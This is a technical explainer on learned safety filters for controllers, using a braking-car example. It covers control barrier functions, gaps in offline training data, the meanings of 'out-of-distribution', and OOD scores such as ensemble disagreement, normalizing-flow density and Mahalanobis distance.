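# Using out-of-distribution scores to choose training samples and labels for learned safety controllers

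## Learned safety filters and where their labels come from

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. In a learned safety filter, a neural network trained on examples of safe and unsafe states does the checking. People and simulators can label only so many examples, so engineers often use another trained network to supply the labels or to predict the outcomes that determine them. This second network is unreliable where it had little training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number, computed for each query, that should rise as the query becomes less like the training data. An acceptance rule compares the score with a threshold, keeping samples that score below it and rejecting those that score above it. Whether the rule makes the finished filter safer depends on what the labels mean and on the consequences of a wrong label.

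### Three kinds of state

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a car driving straight at a wall to illustrate three sets of states. The car's state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v towards it. Its brakes can decelerate it at up to b, which is 5 m/s² in all the figures below. In a collision state, the car has already hit the wall. In an inevitable-collision state, it has not yet hit the wall but is moving too fast for any braking to stop it in time. In a safe state, full braking can still stop it before the wall.

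Braking to a halt from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, and that distance is the boundary of the safe set. At 10 m/s it is 10 metres, so a car 12 metres from the wall is safe, but one 8 metres away will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking. A bump sensor would not yet detect anything wrong.

Control theorists group the collision and inevitable-collision states as the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system ends in failure whatever the controller does. The definition in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) adds a time horizon and a worst-case disturbance, such as wind. Long braking distances are one reason the tube extends beyond the obstacle, and *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) also lists limited steering. The tube therefore depends on the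 machine as well as the scene, and worn brakes enlarge it even when the obstacle is unchanged.

Collision states are easy to label, but inevitable-collision states are hard because the label is a claim about every action the car could have taken, and a recording shows only one. Suppose a driver approaches an obstacle at a steady 10 m/s, never brakes and crashes. Braking would have prevented the crash from 15 metres away but not from 9, and the recorded outcome doesn't distinguish the two states. Labelling the whole approach unsafe would mislabel the state at 15 metres, while labelling everything before the crash safe would mislabel the state at 9 metres. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, leave the stretch before a crash unlabelled, using 1.8 seconds in their simulations. For the steady driver, that is the last 18 metres, and the car could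 still have stopped in time during the first eight of them.

Recordings of successful drives contain no inevitable-collision states, because a car in such a state would have crashed. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an expert who performs a task as well as possible while avoiding the failure set has the same optimal policies as one who avoids the whole backward reachable tube. This is because the tube contains the failure set, and any policy that enters the tube goes on to fail. A learner therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations alone which states are failures and which merely lead to them. Under idealised conditions it recovers the tube of the demonstrator's own vehicle, so some of its "safe" labels would be wrong for a car with weaker brakes.

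### From a barrier to a filter

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a condition on actions. It is a smooth function h of the state x, non-negative on a set of safe states, such that every state in the set has an allowed action u satisfying

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes under the action, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = κh for a constant κ. The inequality limits how fast h may fall. The limit is loose far inside the set, but on the boundary, where h = 0, h may not fall at all. A controller that always picks actions that satisfy the inequality therefore keeps the system in the set.

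The obvious candidate for the car, h = d, does not work. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give two reasons. The rate of change of distance is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the inequality cannot tell a good action from a bad one. And a car that reaches d = 0 while still moving forward has no action that keeps it out of the wall. Their remedy is to subtract the stopping distance:

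h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b) when v > 0, and h(d, v) = d otherwise.

Distance changes at rate −v and speed at rate u, where u lies between −b and b. For a car moving forward,

ḣ = −v − (v/b)u = −v(1 + u/b).

Full braking, u = −b, makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the inequality wherever h ≥ 0. (A car that is standing still or reversing can satisfy it too.) So h is a valid barrier. With α(h) = κh, the inequality rearranges into a cap on acceleration:

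u ≤ b(κh/v − 1).

With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the acceleration cap at 30 metres from the wall is 5 m/s², which is the most the car can do anyway. At 20 metres the cap is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 12 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake fully.

A safety value function V gives, for each state, the smallest safety margin (here, the distance to the wall) that the system will ever have from that state under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. In discrete time, V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′)}, where g(x) is the current margin, u the control input, w the disturbance and x′ the next state. A state x is safe exactly when V(x) ≥ 0.

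For the braking car, V and h are the same function if the margin counts as negative beyond the wall. More generally, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in their review, *The Safety Filter*, that a smooth enough value function is a valid barrier for the largest possible safe set.

Either function yields a filter. With a value function, the filter can work as a switch. It passes the proposed action if V will still be non-negative at the next step under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the action that keeps V highest. With a barrier, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step, choosing the u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the barrier inequality. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this form with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the barrier filter changes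 a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s², but leaves a proposed braking of 4.5 m/s² unchanged. The switch intervenes later and more abruptly, and near the boundary it can flip back and forth between the two controllers.

A few lines of algebra are enough for a car on a line, but nobody has the formula for most robots. Computing V numerically on a grid takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and in their review Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Beyond that, engineers train a network to approximate h or V, though Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on such networks come with no guarantees. The filter in the braking example depends on where the line h = 0 falls, and when a network learns h from labelled states, the labels determine that position.

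### Gaps in offline data

Offline data are recordings collected before training, and the learner cannot add to them. They contain few examples of the situations that matter most to a safety filter. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record on purpose. For example, driving at a wall at 100 km/h to find the safety boundary would be too dangerous.

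Training data can have gaps in actions as well as in states. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barriers offline, notes that recordings carry information only about the actions the recorded driver chose. If training also uses estimated values for other actions, no data constrains those estimates, and they can distort the barrier. Robots that gather their own data can have the same problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose stored experience comes from a policy trained only to stay safe, which may never grasp the bag it is supposed to move. The network learns how safe it is to leave the bag alone, but in use the filter must judge actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which are probably absent from the network's training data.

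One way around this is to generate the missing states. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains a policy to imitate an existing safety filter. Because the filter keeps agents away from danger, the recorded trajectories rarely include the states where its corrections matter most. The method therefore places agents close to walls, obstacles or one another, moving towards them, and uses the filter's correction in each state as the label. No agent has to execute a risky action. But the filter must already give good corrections in those states, so a network trained on the same recordings, which contain few of them, cannot provide the labels.

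Such a network still gives an answer, often a confident one. Training constrains its output only at the training points, and elsewhere the output depends on how the network extends the pattern. Suppose every recording of the car is from speeds below 5 m/s. The true boundary, d = v²/10, is a curve. A network made of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line. If it matches the height and slope of the true curve at 5 m/s and continues straight from there, its boundary is d = 2.5 + (v − 5). At 15 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 12.5 metres, but the true distance is 22.5 metres.

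At 15 m/s and 18 metres from the wall, the car is 5.5 metres on the safe side of the learned boundary but has 4.5 metres less room than it needs. If the network converts its margin into a probability with the standard logistic function, at one unit per metre, it assigns this state a 99.6% probability of being safe. It assigns only 62% to a car at 5 m/s and 3 metres, which is safe and at the edge of the training data. The network's confidence grows with distance from the learned boundary, whether or not there are any data nearby. Such over-confidence is a common fault of neural classifiers, and Hodge and colleagues review many attempts to correct it. A separate score for unfamiliarity is useful because it need not depend on the network's confidence.

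### What a wrong label costs

Labels can be wrong in two directions, and the braking barrier shows how the consequences differ. Suppose wrong "safe" labels have moved the learned boundary too close to the wall, to where it would belong if the car could brake at 6 m/s², when it can brake at only 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, this boundary is 8.3 metres from the wall. A car that reaches it would need to brake at 6 m/s² to satisfy the barrier inequality, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

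If wrong "unsafe" labels push the boundary out to 12.5 metres, the stopping distance with brakes of 4 m/s², the car starts braking 2.5 metres earlier than necessary and stops in time.

That second error does little harm here, but it can be serious in other systems. Hsu and colleagues recall robots that froze in crowds, and prototype cars that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp. A more serious case is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its developers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering. Lift doors call for the opposite priority, since reopening unnecessarily takes only a few seconds.

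A designer who can put numbers on the two errors can derive a rule. Let p be the probability that a state is unsafe, C_S the cost of wrongly calling it safe and C_U the cost of wrongly calling it unsafe. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost only when p·C_S < (1 − p)·C_U, that is, when

p < C_U / (C_S + C_U).

If a wrong "safe" is a hundred times as bad as a wrong "unsafe", the state should be labelled "safe" only when p is below about 1%. The car at 18 metres and 15 m/s still meets this threshold, because the network's estimate of p is 0.4%. Requiring higher confidence does not protect against errors in states where the network's confidence is itself wrong.

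### Where a score can enter

An OOD score can be used at three points in building and running a learned filter. Before training, it can determine which samples the network learns from, for instance by dropping a simulated drive once the simulating network has left the region its own data cover. It can also select which samples a model may label, so that a network trained on slow driving labels only other slow states. Once the filter is running, the score can determine whether to trust a particular output.

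The most familiar use of out-of-distribution scores is at run time. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) adjust a barrier's parameters while the robot moves. Several networks predict how each candidate setting will perform, and the system discards a setting if the networks disagree by more than a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold using ranked held-out scores. They argue that a confident extrapolation can do more harm than a cautious setting, because a bad parameter directly changes which actions the filter permits. Yu and colleagues use the same rejection test to label states and, later, to screen actions on the robot.

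When a running system rejects an output as unreliable, it can fall back on an action its designer chose, such as braking. Rejecting a sample before training triggers no such fallback. If the car's training set simply omits the fast states, the trained filter will still return a value at 15 m/s by extrapolating from the remaining samples.

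## What it means for a state to lie within the training data

In the braking example, a network trained on speeds below 5 m/s gave a badly wrong answer at 15 m/s, which is plainly outside its training data. Other cases are harder to classify. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that the field has no generally accepted definition of out-of-distribution data. Researchers use "in-distribution" for at least five properties, and a sample can have some of them without the others. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity is risky because people may mistake progress on one kind of unfamiliar data for progress on every kind.

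### Five properties

Suppose the training inputs came from a distribution with probability density p(x). The support of the distribution is the region where p(x) is above zero. It contains every input that the data-gathering process could have produced, however rarely. If a limiter kept the car below 5 m/s during recording, then 15 m/s is outside the support. However, a finite recording does not show where the support ends. Gaussian sensor noise also extends the support to the whole space, because it gives every possible reading a density above zero.

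High density is a stricter property, requiring p(x) to reach some threshold τ. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density depends on how engineers choose to describe the state. Suppose the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, which gives every speed a density of 0.1. If an engineer instead stores each speed v as a stopping distance, v²/10, the density becomes 0.5/v, which is 0.5 at 1 m/s and 0.05 at 10 m/s. With a threshold of 0.08, every recorded state passes in the speed version, but those above 6.25 m/s fail in the stopping-distance version, even though both versions describe the same drives.

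In high dimensions, the densest point can be far from any sample. If 100 sensors each read zero plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where every sensor reads exactly zero, but a typical reading is about 10 units from that point. A reading of all zeros is more likely to come from a disconnected cable, but a density threshold would accept it.

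The training data lie near a set called the training manifold, which often has a much lower dimension than the input space. An input is near the manifold if it lies within some radius r of it.

The fourth property is that the training data determine the model's output. Epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data) is low where all models of the chosen type that fit the data give nearly the same output. How far that region extends depends on the type of model. An engineer who knows that stopping distance is v²/(2b) can find b from one precise braking test at 5 m/s and then calculate the distance at 15 m/s, far outside the support. An engineer who wrongly assumes a straight line can fit it to tests at 4 and 5 m/s and get an equally definite answer of 11.5 metres at 15 m/s, about half the true 22.5.

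Finally, people sometimes use "in-distribution" to mean that the model is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. Two networks trained on the same recordings will usually have different scopes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. It may fail on a rare European sign because few training images contain it, or on another sign because the detector did not learn it under the settings that gave the best overall training score. A Chinese sign, by contrast, lies outside the conditions the designers planned for.

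### Why raw distance misleads

Manifolds arise because measurements constrain one another. For example, a car's ground speed and wheel speed are equal while the tyres grip, so recordings of normal driving lie along a line in the two-dimensional space of these speeds.

Suppose the recordings cover town driving up to 12 m/s and motorway driving above 18 m/s. A car at 15 m/s with its wheels turning at the matching speed is 4.2 units from the nearest recording. A car sliding at 5 m/s with its wheels turning at only 2 m/s is 2.1 units from the nearest one. The skid is therefore the more familiar state by raw distance, even though the tyres are sliding and the brakes may no longer deliver their usual 5 m/s² of deceleration. Measuring distance from the line where wheel speed equals car speed reverses the ranking, since the car at 15 m/s is on the line and the skid is 2.1 units from it.

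Irrelevant measurements make raw distance even less informative. Two typical states that differ only by independent noise in 100 irrelevant readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, are about 14.1 units apart. If they also differ by 3 units in the one reading that matters, the distance rises only to about 14.5.

Camera images have many thousands of dimensions, so methods often measure distance between features, the internal values a network computes from an image, as Sinha and colleagues note. Features help, but many of them are irrelevant. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of a standard distance score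 by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for detecting one kind made other kinds harder to detect.

A network may also never learn the features needed to tell new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for dogs and cats overlapped. The distance score's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

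### States paired with actions

A safety filter evaluates actions, so the query is usually a state x together with an action u, and the barrier inequality contains both. Even a value function V(x), which takes only the state as input, depends on the effect of the best available action.

The probability of a recorded state-action pair (x, u) is p(x)·β(u | x), where the behaviour policy β gives the probability that the recorded driver chose action u in state x. A score computed from the state alone ignores β. Suppose the driver always held a steady speed when travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the wall. The recordings cover that state but contain no examples of full braking in it.

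Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that unfamiliar actions can cause large errors in networks that estimate Q(x, u), the total future reward after taking action u in state x. Each training target has the form r + γQ(x′, π(x′)), where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and π(x′) is the action that the policy being trained would choose in the next state x′. The next state comes from the recorded data, but that action may not, and then the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

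In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two agents learned from the same stored data, but only one had chosen the actions in it. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, an agent learned only from expert behaviour. Its network overestimated the value of actions the expert had not taken, so the agent soon switched to those actions and failed to learn the task.

An agent that can act in the world would try an action whose value it overestimates and discover the mistake, but an offline learner has no way to check, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. Giving some recorded samples more weight does not help either. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that reweighting cannot reconstruct a state-action pair that is absent from the data.

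How familiar an action needs to be is a separate choice. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) allow any action for which β(u | x) exceeds a small threshold ε. They consider it too strict to require the learned policy to choose each action about as often as the driver did. If the driver acted almost at random, the learned policy would have to do the same, even where the data were good enough to learn a much better one.

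A threshold on the joint probability gives different results from a threshold on β. For example, one state might make up 10% of the recordings, and the driver might choose a particular action there once in a thousand times. Another state might make up only 0.01% of the recordings, and the driver might always choose the same action there. Both state-action pairs have a joint probability of 0.0001, so a threshold on the joint probability must treat them the same way. With ε = 0.01, the rule of Kumar and colleagues rejects the unusual action in the common state and accepts the usual action in the rare one.

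A sequence of actions can carry a system into unfamiliar states even when each action is familiar. To address this, *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) combines a density model with Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability. The method is meant to keep the system in-distribution along its whole trajectory.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the five properties to queries the braking car might produce.

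| Query | In the support | High density | Near the manifold | Data determine the output | Model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but well-learned emergency stop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State between two clusters | No | No | If the manifold spans the gap | Depends on the type of model | Unknown |
| Familiar state, new action | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Familiar state on the safety boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a probability | About half the time |
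| New state, model happens to be right | No | No | No | No | Yes |

For the emergency stop, suppose 200 of 100,000 recorded braking manoeuvres are full stops from 10 m/s, and the stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The average over 200 stops is accurate to about 4 centimetres, which is ample for locating the safety boundary. But these stops make up only 0.2% of the recordings, so a rule that rejects the least dense 1% could easily discard them all, even though they are the most important ones for training the filter.

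A car travelling at 15 m/s could lie between a cluster of town speeds and a cluster of motorway speeds. Interpolation works there if the same smooth law holds on both sides of the gap. It fails when the clusters represent alternatives. For example, if some recorded cars pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle. Lying between training examples is hardly a usable criterion for images, because even ordinary test images almost never do, according to earlier work cited by Guérin and colleagues.

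A model can be right about a state outside its training data. For example, a network trained only at speeds below 5 m/s labels a car moving at 15 m/s as safe both 18 metres and 40 metres from a wall. The label is wrong at 18 metres but correct at 40. Both states are equally far outside the range of training speeds, so rejecting every state at 15 m/s removes the correct label as well as the dangerous one.

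### Ambiguity and novelty

In the state on the safety boundary, the car is travelling at 10 m/s with 10 metres left to stop. If its stopping distance varies around 10 metres, half of all full stops from this state end in a collision. More recordings would bring the estimated probability closer to 50%, but they would not make either label reliable. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome. It depends on what the car measures, so a sensor for wet roads might explain part of the variation and reduce the uncertainty.

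Here the designer needs to weigh the consequences, and calling the state unfamiliar would not help. If stopping distances are normally distributed, the 1% limit from the earlier example moves the boundary out to 11.2 metres.

A single probability cannot show whether a state is ambiguous or new. If two networks both give a state a 50% chance of being safe, their predictions agree that the outcome is uncertain. If one network predicts 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the predictions disagree because the data do not determine the answer.

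Li and colleagues found that detectors based on a classifier's confidence are poor at distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have several right labels. Networks are uncertain about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution, and confidence scores separated them from images of unseen categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a category absent from their training, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

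Many researchers therefore try to measure epistemic uncertainty separately. Li and colleagues object that adding more familiar data makes the plausible models agree everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in training. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew. But that experiment retrained only a final linear layer, and models that simple have little room to disagree once they have plenty of data. Flexible networks trained below 5 m/s can still make different predictions at 15 m/s, however many slow drives the engineers record.

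*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty with one of aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric measure did better on familiar data, as theory predicts, but the epistemic measure did not show the expected advantage on shifted data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two related problems. In November 2022, Guérin and colleagues argued that solving one does not solve the other, and Jaeger and colleagues published a similar criticism. Guérin and colleagues call error detection "out-of-model-scope detection" and argue that researchers should judge runtime monitors by it.

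The researchers tested the argument on three collections of small images, pairing each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained images from new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes. They tested each pairing with two network designs, for 54 scenarios in total. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected exactly those images.

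Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios with new categories, where detection should help most. The errors it missed there were on familiar images. For altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. A network that is 95% accurate makes 500 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new categories, all of which the network must get wrong, a detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. When new situations are rare, even a perfect detector could miss most errors.

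The choice of test also affects which method looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Jaeger and colleagues found that, across a realistic range of failures, no published method they tested beat a simple baseline: the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best mainly on images very different from the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Probability-based scores were best at finding errors on familiar images,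 while scores based on the geometry of the features did better under strong shifts for convolutional networks, a common design for images. An engineer who wants to catch both kinds of failure may therefore need more than one score.

The number of correct answers a rule loses by rejecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the model. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested several networks on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar categories in unfamiliar styles. A standard network classified 36.2% of the images correctly, and a large network trained on much more varied data classified 87.7% correctly. Rejecting the whole set would therefore discard far more correct answers from the second network. Averly and Chao propose accepting an input only if the model in use classifies it correctly.

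Guérin and colleagues also applied this principle to the data used to build a monitor. Engineers usually fit monitors to all the training samples, as examples of acceptable inputs. One of the networks had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their category. A single outlier like this can stretch the box that the Outside-the-Box monitor uses to mark acceptable inputs. Leaving out misclassified samples raised the average share of errors that this monitor caught from 75% to 77%. The share of rejected inputs that were real errors stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test detected a very slight fall.

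The gain is small, and the test covered only one monitor. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also identifies outlying training features as a weakness, this time in detectors that measure distance. For a safety filter, cleaning up misclassified samples is harder when another network supplied the labels, because finding those samples requires true labels from a simulator, a person or an observed outcome.

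## Scores that measure unfamiliarity

The five senses of "in-distribution" require different measurements. Disagreement between networks indicates whether the training data determine the output. A density model estimates how common a state is, while distance and reconstruction error estimate how far it lies from the training manifold. Each method misjudges some inputs in a predictable way. In every formula below, a higher score means a less familiar query.

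### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of n networks that engineers train for the same task, starting from different random weights. For a query x, network i predicts a vector fᵢ(x), such as a pedestrian's next position. The ensemble's prediction is the average f̄(x), and its spread is the covariance matrix

C(x) = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))(fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))ᵀ.

Several summaries turn this matrix into a single score. The trace adds the variances along the axes, and the spectral norm is the variance in the direction where the networks disagree most. If the predicted positions have a variance of 4 m² along the road and none across it, both equal 4 m². If the variance is 2 m² in every direction, the trace is still 4 m², but the spectral norm is 2 m².

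Networks that fit the same data well must make nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful, but their initial differences can persist elsewhere. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) also train each network on a different subset of the data, which is another reason the predictions can differ where recordings are sparse.

However, networks of the same design can extrapolate in similar ways. Suppose three of the piecewise-linear networks trained on braking below 5 m/s predict stopping distances that rise with slopes of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 beyond that speed. At 15 m/s they predict 12, 12.5 and 13 metres, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 metres, but the true stopping distance is 22.5 metres. An acceptance rule that allowed a standard deviation of up to 1 metre would admit this sample.

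### Separating disagreement from noise

Many networks predict a distribution instead of a single value. If network i predicts an outcome with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction has two parts:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of the σᵢ² estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the noise the networks expect even if their means are right. The variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. (It divides by n here, not by n − 1.)

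A similar split uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The combined prediction is the average of the members' distributions. Shyam and colleagues subtract the members' average entropy from the entropy of this combined prediction, which leaves only the spread that comes from disagreement. In the earlier example of two networks judging a state, the difference is zero when both predict 50%, and it is ln 2, the largest value two networks can produce, when one predicts 100% and the other 0%.

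The usual entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of normal distributions, so Shyam and colleagues replace it with the quadratic Rényi entropy, H₂(p) = −ln ∫ p(y)² dy, which does. The resulting score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

JRD = H₂(mixture) − average of H₂(pᵢ).

For two normal predictions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, it reduces to

JRD = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))).

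Suppose two ensembles, each with two networks, predict the stopping distance of a car at 10 m/s. One ensemble learned from many stops on roads with varying grip, and both of its networks predict 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The other learned from only a few stops. Its networks predict 9.2 and 10.8 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres.

| Score | Networks agree on a noisy outcome | Networks disagree |
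|---|---|---|
| Total variance (m²) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the networks' variances (m²) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the networks' means (m²) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the mixture, H₂ | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Average entropy of the networks, H₂ | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0 | 0.54 |

The variance of the means and the Jensen-Rényi divergence clearly separate the two ensembles. Total variance cannot separate them, and the entropy of the mixture barely does. A rule based on total variance would reject well-recorded but noisy stops as readily as poorly recorded ones.

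Shyam and colleagues tested whether noise makes the entropy difference misleading. Their simulated agent explored a chain of 50 states by seeking out actions whose results its networks predicted differently. It tried every transition in about 15 episodes, while two standard exploration methods had covered about 40% of them after 60 episodes. When the researchers made one end of the chain behave randomly, the agent took longer but still explored the transitions.

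The Jensen-Rényi divergence can exaggerate small disagreements when the predicted noise is very small. Two networks whose means differ by 1 centimetre, each with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, score 0.69. The networks 1.6 metres apart score only 0.54, although a centimetre hardly matters to a braking car. Shyam and colleagues therefore move every predicted variance most of the way towards a fixed upper limit. With their setting and a limit of 1 m², the centimetre disagreement scores almost zero and the 1.6-metre one scores 0.28.

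A robot that can collect its own data can use the score to choose which states to visit, whereas an offline learner can only avoid high-scoring states. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) rewards a robot during training for visiting states where the ensemble's predictions disagree strongly, as measured by Jensen-Rényi divergence. The disagreement shrinks as the robot collects more data.

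### Density from a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a network f that converts each input x into a vector z of the same size through reversible steps. Training adjusts f so that the converted data follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal. The score is the negative log-density of the input:

−ln p(x) = −ln p_z(f(x)) − ln |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x. For example, if a sensor's readings are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the flow is f(x) = (x − 5)/2 and the determinant is ½. A reading of 5 scores 1.6 and a reading of 11 scores 6.1. The score approximates the high-density sense of in-distribution, so it also depends on how engineers describe the state.

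Flows often fail to identify unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the negative log-density in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 bits lower per image. An acceptance rule based on this flow would admit the house numbers before the CIFAR-10 photographs.

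The fault occurred in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood. In Glow, most of the difference in likelihood came from the determinant. But the problem remained when Nalisnick and colleagues trained flows whose determinant was the same for every image.

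Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in any photograph, rather than what the picture shows. They improved detection by changing the network's layers to favour content. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) tested five flow designs and found that simpler images land in denser regions of the converted space. Treating complexity as a separate variable reduced the problem. A covered camera lens produces a blank image, which is about as simple as an image can be, so a flow might rate it as highly familiar.

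### Distance in feature space

Distance scores usually compare features, written φ(x), instead of raw inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the training mean μ, relative to the spread of the training features in each direction:

D(x) = √((φ(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training features. With a classifier, engineers often compute the distance to each class mean and take the smallest. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the k-th closest training example. Both approximate nearness to the training manifold, but they make different assumptions about its shape.

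The Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score can rank the skidding car and a normally driven car in opposite orders. Suppose the features are ground speed and wheel speed, each with a mean of 15 m/s. The recordings have a standard deviation of 10 m/s along the line where the speeds match and 0.2 m/s across it, and none covers speeds between 12 and 18 m/s. The skid, with a ground speed of 5 m/s and a wheel speed of 2 m/s, has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10.7, while a car driving normally at 15 m/s has a distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 reverses this order because it depends on the gap in the recordings, which the Mahalanobis distance does not take into account.

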